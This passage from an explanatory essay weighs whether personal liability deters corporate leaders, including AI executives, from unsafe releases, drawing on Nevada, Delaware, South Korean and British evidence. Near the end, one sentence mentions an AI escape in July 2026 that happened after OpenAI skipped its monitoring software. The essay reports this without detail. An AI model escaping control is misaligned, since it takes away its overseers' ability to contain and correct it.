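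That approach is too uncertain for criminal law. The certification therefore limits prison to knowing falsehoods about facts, such as whether a test took place or who objected. A jury can decide those questions without settling how to measure a model's safety. As the science improves, a regulator could issue specific orders, with personal penalties for disobeying them, as Britain does under the Online Safety Act. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a law that would require companies to show they were taking reasonable precautions, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). Congress could also require the chief executive's signature under such a law, without first defining a safe model.

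## Does the threat of personal liability make leaders more careful?

The threat of personal liability probably makes leaders somewhat more careful, but the evidence that it prevents serious harm is weak. Most of the research measures company accounts, share prices and boards' habits rather than injuries. The main study of injuries found no clear fall in deaths at work under a South Korean law that can send chief executives to prison. None of this research is about AI companies, whose founders may gain far more from a release than a court could take from them.

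### What a leader stands to lose

In standard economic theory, the threat of personal liability deters a leader from releasing a model when the expected personal cost exceeds the personal gain. The expected cost is the chance that the release causes serious harm, multiplied by the chance that someone then sues the leader, the chance that the suit succeeds, and the loss that neither the company nor an insurer will cover.

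Suppose a chief executive can release a model now or test it for three more months. (The numbers here are invented.) Releasing it now brings a $100,000 bonus but raises the chance of a disaster by two percentage points. After a disaster, there is a 50% chance that someone sues the chief executive and a 20% chance that the suit succeeds. A judgment would take all $60 million the chief executive owns.

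| Situation | Calculation | Expected personal cost |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 2% × 50% × 20% × $60 million | $120,000 |
| The company or an insurer pays all but $1 million | 2% × 50% × 20% × $1 million | $2,000 |
| The same insurance, plus a 10% chance of prison after a disaster | $2,000 + (2% × 10% × $60 million) | $122,000 |
| A disaster so large that no court can respond | 2% × 0 | $0 |

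Without insurance, the threat of personal liability is just large enough to make the chief executive wait. Insurance almost eliminates that threat, as it usually does for outside directors, who rarely pay with their own money. A modest chance of prison restores it, assuming the chief executive would give up the whole $60 million to stay free.

Leaders can't pay more than they own, so someone with less than $60 million faces the same expected cost whether a disaster does $60 million of harm or $60 billion. If the disaster killed the people who would have sued, or stopped the courts from working, the expected cost would fall to zero. The threat of liability therefore does least to deter the catastrophes that AI leaders have warned about.

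### Why not just punish the company?

Personal liability is meant to reach the person who decided to release the model. A fine on the company falls on its stockholders, while the executive gets the bonus for an early launch. An executive who expects to leave within two years may not be there when the lawsuits arrive. If the company goes bankrupt, further penalties have no effect on it.

A well-run company can solve part of this problem itself by firing an executive who took foolish risks or withholding their pay. That is harder if the executive controls the board.

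Founders differ from salaried executives because they own so much stock. A founder with 5% of a company worth $1 trillion loses $500 million when its value falls by 1%. A large penalty on the company could hurt that founder more than any likely personal judgment. The argument for personal liability is therefore stronger for salaried executives, and for disasters that would wipe out the company.

### The cost of too much caution

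Personal liability can lead executives to delay models that would be good for society, because they are liable for a model's harms but don't receive most of its benefits. If a medical model would save a thousand lives and cause ten deaths, a chief executive might still keep it off the market for fear that the families of the ten would sue, while the thousand would never know it could have saved them.

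Good directors may also refuse to serve if they risk personal liability. Delaware's legislature gave this reason in 1986 when it first allowed exculpation clauses, which shield directors from some claims for damages. In AI, the candidates most worried about a disaster might be the first to decline, leaving the seats to people who take the danger less seriously.

The threat of personal liability can also reduce what leaders know, because employees may stop putting warnings in writing. Some research on shareholder suits fits this concern. *Shareholder Litigation Rights and Stock Price Crash Risk*, by Obaydin, Zurbruegg and colleagues, found that share prices became less likely to collapse suddenly when derivative suits became harder to bring. It linked this to companies hoarding less bad news, which tends to come out all at once after being hidden for months. However, the study relies on a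 change in state law whose effect on lawsuits is in doubt.

### What happened when Nevada weakened liability?

The clearest way to test deterrence is to compare companies in a place where the law changed with companies elsewhere. In 2001 Nevada exempted directors and officers from paying damages to the company for breaches of duty, including the duty of loyalty, unless they had committed intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. The change applied automatically, without a stockholder vote.

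Donelson and Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, found that after Nevada reduced leaders' liability, companies there lost value and performed worse, and their chief executives' pay depended less on results. The companies also had to correct more honest mistakes in their published accounts. This is the most relevant finding for AI, because it suggests carelessness rather than theft. Chen, Li and Shen (2020), in *Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting*, found that banks charged Nevada companies higher interest and imposed stricter conditions after the change, which suggests that lenders expected trouble too.

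Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?*, disputes Donelson and Yust's finding that company value fell after the reform. Their sample was small, with 132 companies and 2,370 annual observations, and it left out companies that had moved into or out of Nevada. When Eldar repeated the analysis with those companies included, the effect on value was small and no longer statistically significant. Eldar also tested 106 companies' share prices around the time of the reform and found no fall.

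Eldar's most damaging point is that about two thirds of the Nevada companies in the sample already had the same protection in their charters. The reform changed little for them, so it is hard to see how it could have made their leaders careless. This criticism also weakens the result about accounting mistakes, although Eldar did not retest that result.

Nevada changed its law again in 2017, confirming that directors need not put stockholders first and making directors harder to sue. *What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?* (Bennett, Stulz and Wang, 2026) compared 151 Nevada companies with 3,041 others over the two years before and after. The Nevada companies' value fell by 4.2% relative to the others. Their boards also became less diligent. The chance that at least one director missed more than a quarter of the year's meetings rose by 6.4 percentage points, from a very low base.

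Bennett and colleagues also found that an outside agency's scores for the companies' treatment of the environment fell by 6%, and its scores for their treatment of employees, customers and communities fell by about 16%. Directors had gained more freedom to help these groups and apparently did not use it. But the 2017 law changed both the directors' purpose and their liability, so nobody can tell which change mattered. The scores are also ratings of companies' conduct, so a lower score does not mean that more people were hurt.

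### The trouble with the universal demand laws

Much of the other research relies on "universal demand" laws, which 23 states adopted between 1989 and 2005. These laws require stockholders to ask the board to sue before filing a derivative suit themselves, even when asking seems futile. Because states adopted them at different times, researchers could compare companies already covered with companies not yet covered.

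The results support both sides. Adhikari, Agrawal and Sharma (2025), in *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?*, found that executives and directors made more money trading their own companies' shares after the laws passed, especially when they sold. That suggests the threat of a suit had restrained them. But according to *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation*, companies also spent more on research and produced more patents in fields new to them, which suggests the threat had made them too cautious.

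Both conclusions assume that the laws reduced the threat, but the laws may not have done so. *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks* (Toynbee 2021) describes a dataset of derivative suits against American public companies from 1996 to 2015. Toynbee and three co-authors built the dataset and found no significant change in the number of suits after a state adopted such a law. A stockholder whose demand the board refuses can still challenge the refusal in court, and some states do not enforce the demand requirement.

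Leaders might have behaved differently just because they thought the risk had fallen, so the team also looked at accounting, disclosure, executive pay and governance. Some of these changed, but the results depended on small choices in the statistical model, and some of the changes had started before the laws passed. More than twenty studies had used the laws in this way. Dain Donelson, one of Toynbee's co-authors, had also co-written the first Nevada study, so at least one of the critics does not doubt deterrence on principle.

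### Do companies act as if officers are afraid?

If the fear of damages were distorting officers' decisions, companies should be eager to remove it. They were eager to do so for directors in 1986, and over 90% of a sample of 180 large Delaware companies adopted an exculpation clause within about a year. Since August 2022 companies have been able to cover senior officers too, but *Sticky Charters?* (Frankenreiter and Talley, 2026) found that fewer than 20% did so within two years. Even among companies that first sold shares to the public after the reform, and could easily have included the clause from the start, a slight majority left it out. Investors hardly reacted when a company proposed one.

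Frankenreiter and Talley suggest that companies may have other ways to protect officers, or may be waiting to see how courts treat the new clauses. The clauses also don't cover derivative suits. The study measures how many companies adopted the protection, not whether officers became less careful afterward. Still, its results weaken the argument that officers were too afraid of negligence suits to act.

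There is better evidence that directors respond when a specific threat increases. In 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court unexpectedly made it easier to sue directors over the pay they award themselves. *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (Donelson, Tori and Yust, 2019) found that some companies then changed the membership of the committee that sets pay, while others cut directors' pay or saw less insider trading. But making a powerful model safe takes far more work than cutting directors' pay.

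### Tougher rules for managers in South Korea and Britain

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, is a much harsher threat. If a worker dies because a company neglected its safety duties, the person in charge, usually the chief executive, can go to prison for a year or more. The Act also covers products that harm the public (*Serious Accidents Punishment Act*, English text, Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2021). At first the rules on workplace accidents applied only to businesses with at least 50 employees and to large construction projects.

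Companies enlarged their safety departments before the act took effect because they wanted to avoid becoming the first case and were especially sensitive to the possible detention of the chief executive, according to Asia Business Daily's *Companies Busy 'Expanding Safety Organizations' Ahead of Serious Accident Punishment Act Enforcement*. The act also introduced company fines of up to 5 billion won (about $3.5 million) and damages of up to five times the victims' losses, so the threat to the chief executive was not the only reason to hire safety staff.

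It is not clear that the new departments have saved lives. Park, Woo and Lee compared national accident statistics from 2017 to 2023 for businesses the act covered and businesses it did not, and found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths. Rates of work-related disease did fall in construction, but such diseases often take years to develop, so a law only two years old may not be the cause.

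Other observers are more hopeful. Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Korean newspaper, pointed out that 12 fewer people died in 2023 at the larger workplaces the act covered, and quoted a safety professor who thought it was too early to judge. A survey by the National Assembly Research Service in August 2025 found a significant fall in deaths only at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees, which the act had covered since January 2024. But BizHankook reports that the number of construction projects started fell by about 24% in 2023 and 6% in 2024, which by itself would reduce deaths on building sites.

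Weak enforcement may explain the disappointing results. In the same survey, 917 of 1,252 cases were still unresolved, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. Courts acquitted 10.7% of defendants, more than three times the usual rate, and suspended 85.7% of sentences. The average fine was 72.8 million won, or about $50,000. A chief executive who read those figures would conclude that prison was unlikely. The theory predicts little deterrence when the chance of punishment is this low, however severe the statutory punishment.

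It has also been hard to convict the people at the top. A quarry run by Sampyo Industries collapsed two days after the act took effect. Prosecutors argued that the chairman, Jeong Dowon, had condoned and ordered a dangerous method of digging, but a judge acquitted him in February 2026. Legal experts told Asia Business Daily that it was hard for prosecutors to prove a concrete link between an owner and an accident.

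The act may have produced the defensive behavior that critics of personal liability predict. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* describes complaints that staff spend their time on paperwork that protects the chief executive instead of on safety. If these documents mainly offer reassurance, a board may learn no more about a danger than it would if employees wrote too little down.

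A team led by Kyunghyun Kim found that companies in accident-prone industries received lower environmental and social scores after the act, perhaps because compliance took money from other projects (Asia Business Daily's *Keimyung University Professor Kyunghyun Kim's Team Empirically Analyzes*). These kinds of scores also fell in Nevada when liability became weaker. Both results could be correct, since the laws and companies were very different, but they are a good reason not to use such scores to measure how careful leaders are.

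Park and Hahn (2024) use game theory in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* to show that tougher penalties for executives do not guarantee fewer accidents, because the outcome also depends on how much control executives have over their workers. AI executives have a similar problem controlling their models. Heavier penalties can't produce safety methods that don't yet exist, but they can still persuade executives not to release a model.

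Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which makes a named manager responsible for each part of a bank's business, has been reviewed more favorably. The Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated it in 2020, largely by surveying banks, insurers and their managers, and a large majority said it had improved behavior. They may well be right, but managers who need the regulator's approval have a reason to praise its rules, and a survey can't show how managers would have behaved without those rules.

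### How much of this applies to AI companies?

Nevada's companies are a poor guide to the leading AI developers. In Eldar's sample, the median Nevada company had less than $17 million in assets. The studies also mostly cover things that leaders understand and control, such as accounts, attendance and pay.

The first difference in AI is the size of the potential gain. Suppose that waiting three months would let a rival take customers, lowering the value of a founder's shares by $50 million. The highest expected cost in the earlier example, $122,000, would hardly affect the decision. A founder worth billions could also lose $60 million without living any differently. Prison would matter more, but only if the founder thought it was a real possibility.

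Competition can also remove much of a leader's moral reason to delay releasing a dangerous model. A chief executive who believes that a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month may conclude that waiting protects nobody. The legal risk remains, because victims would sue the company whose model hurt them. Liability could ease the competitive pressure if it applied equally to every developer, since each leader would know that the others had the same reason to be careful. But rivals in other countries would be largely out of reach, and a SpaceX officer in Texas has more protection against stockholders than an officer of a Delaware company.

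Many leaders also sincerely think the risk is acceptable. The expected cost they weigh depends on their own estimate of the danger rather than the actual danger. If the chief executive in the example thought that releasing early added a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, rather than 1 in 50, the expected cost with insurance and the threat of prison would fall from $122,000 to $610. People who choose to build a technology they call dangerous are probably more confident than most that they can handle it. A negligence rule helps a little, because a court judges the leader by what a reasonable person would have thought, but a confident leader may not expect a case ever to arise.

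AI companies have changed their products after being sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. Character Technologies stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November, about a year after Megan Garcia sued. Both suits named individuals, so the threat of personal liability may have contributed to these changes, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

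But the companies were defendants too, and they were under pressure from regulators, legislators, parents and the press. The personal threat is an especially unlikely explanation at Character Technologies, because both founders had left for Google in August 2024, before Garcia sued, and no longer ran the product when it was changed. OpenAI's case is less clear, but nothing public shows that naming Altman as a defendant affected the decision.

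Comparing xAI, whose owner has strong legal protection in Texas, with OpenAI or Anthropic in Delaware would not easily show whether the threat of liability makes leaders more careful. The companies also differ in their founders, products, investors and attitudes to risk, and any of these could explain a difference in safety.

Boeing's experience suggests that a company's committees are an unreliable measure of how careful its leaders are. Its board created a safety committee after the 737 MAX crashes, which is the kind of change that oversight suits are meant to encourage, yet a door plug later blew out of one of its planes. The committee may have prevented other accidents, but its existence doesn't prove that it made the planes safer.

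### Getting leaders to look, and getting them to stop

Leaders need an incentive to look for undetected dangers, but a law that punishes only knowing wrongdoing can discourage them from looking. Suppose again that a chief executive will earn a $100,000 bonus for releasing a model now, that a further test has a 20% chance of finding a serious danger, and that releasing the model after such a result would mean certain prison. Skipping the test guarantees the bonus, while running it leaves only an 80% chance of earning it, which is worth $80,000 on average. Under this law, the chief executive can therefore expect to earn $20,000 more by skipping the test.

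A penalty for skipping the test can reverse that choice. If the law required the test, imposed an uninsurable penalty of $200,000 for skipping it, and gave regulators a 50% chance of noticing, the expected penalty would be $100,000. Skipping the test would then be worth nothing on average, while running it would still be worth $80,000. The penalty doesn't need to be enormous, because regulators can check whether a test took place without waiting for a disaster. The expected penalty therefore doesn't depend on the small chance of harm, which made the expected cost so low in the first example.

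The penalty would have to increase with the stakes, however. If the bonus were $1 million, the chief executive would lose $200,000 on average by running the test, which is more than the expected penalty, and would again be better off skipping it. Someone independent should also choose the tests, or a company could satisfy the law with easy ones, as Korean companies allegedly do with paperwork. Such a penalty could address failures like OpenAI's, which did not run its monitoring software before the July 2026 escape.

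If leaders know about a danger and accept it, more testing won't help, because they have already read the results. They need an incentive to stop. The personal penalty would have to outweigh a gain that may be worth billions to a founder, and deter someone who honestly thinks a disaster is unlikely. A penalty that large would also give leaders more reason to avoid learning about dangers, and would discourage them from releasing useful models.

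Personal penalties for disobeying a regulator's order would work better here, because their effect doesn't depend on how dangerous the leader thinks the model is. A chief executive who doubts that a model will ever hurt anyone would still almost certainly expect the regulator to notice a public release it had forbidden.
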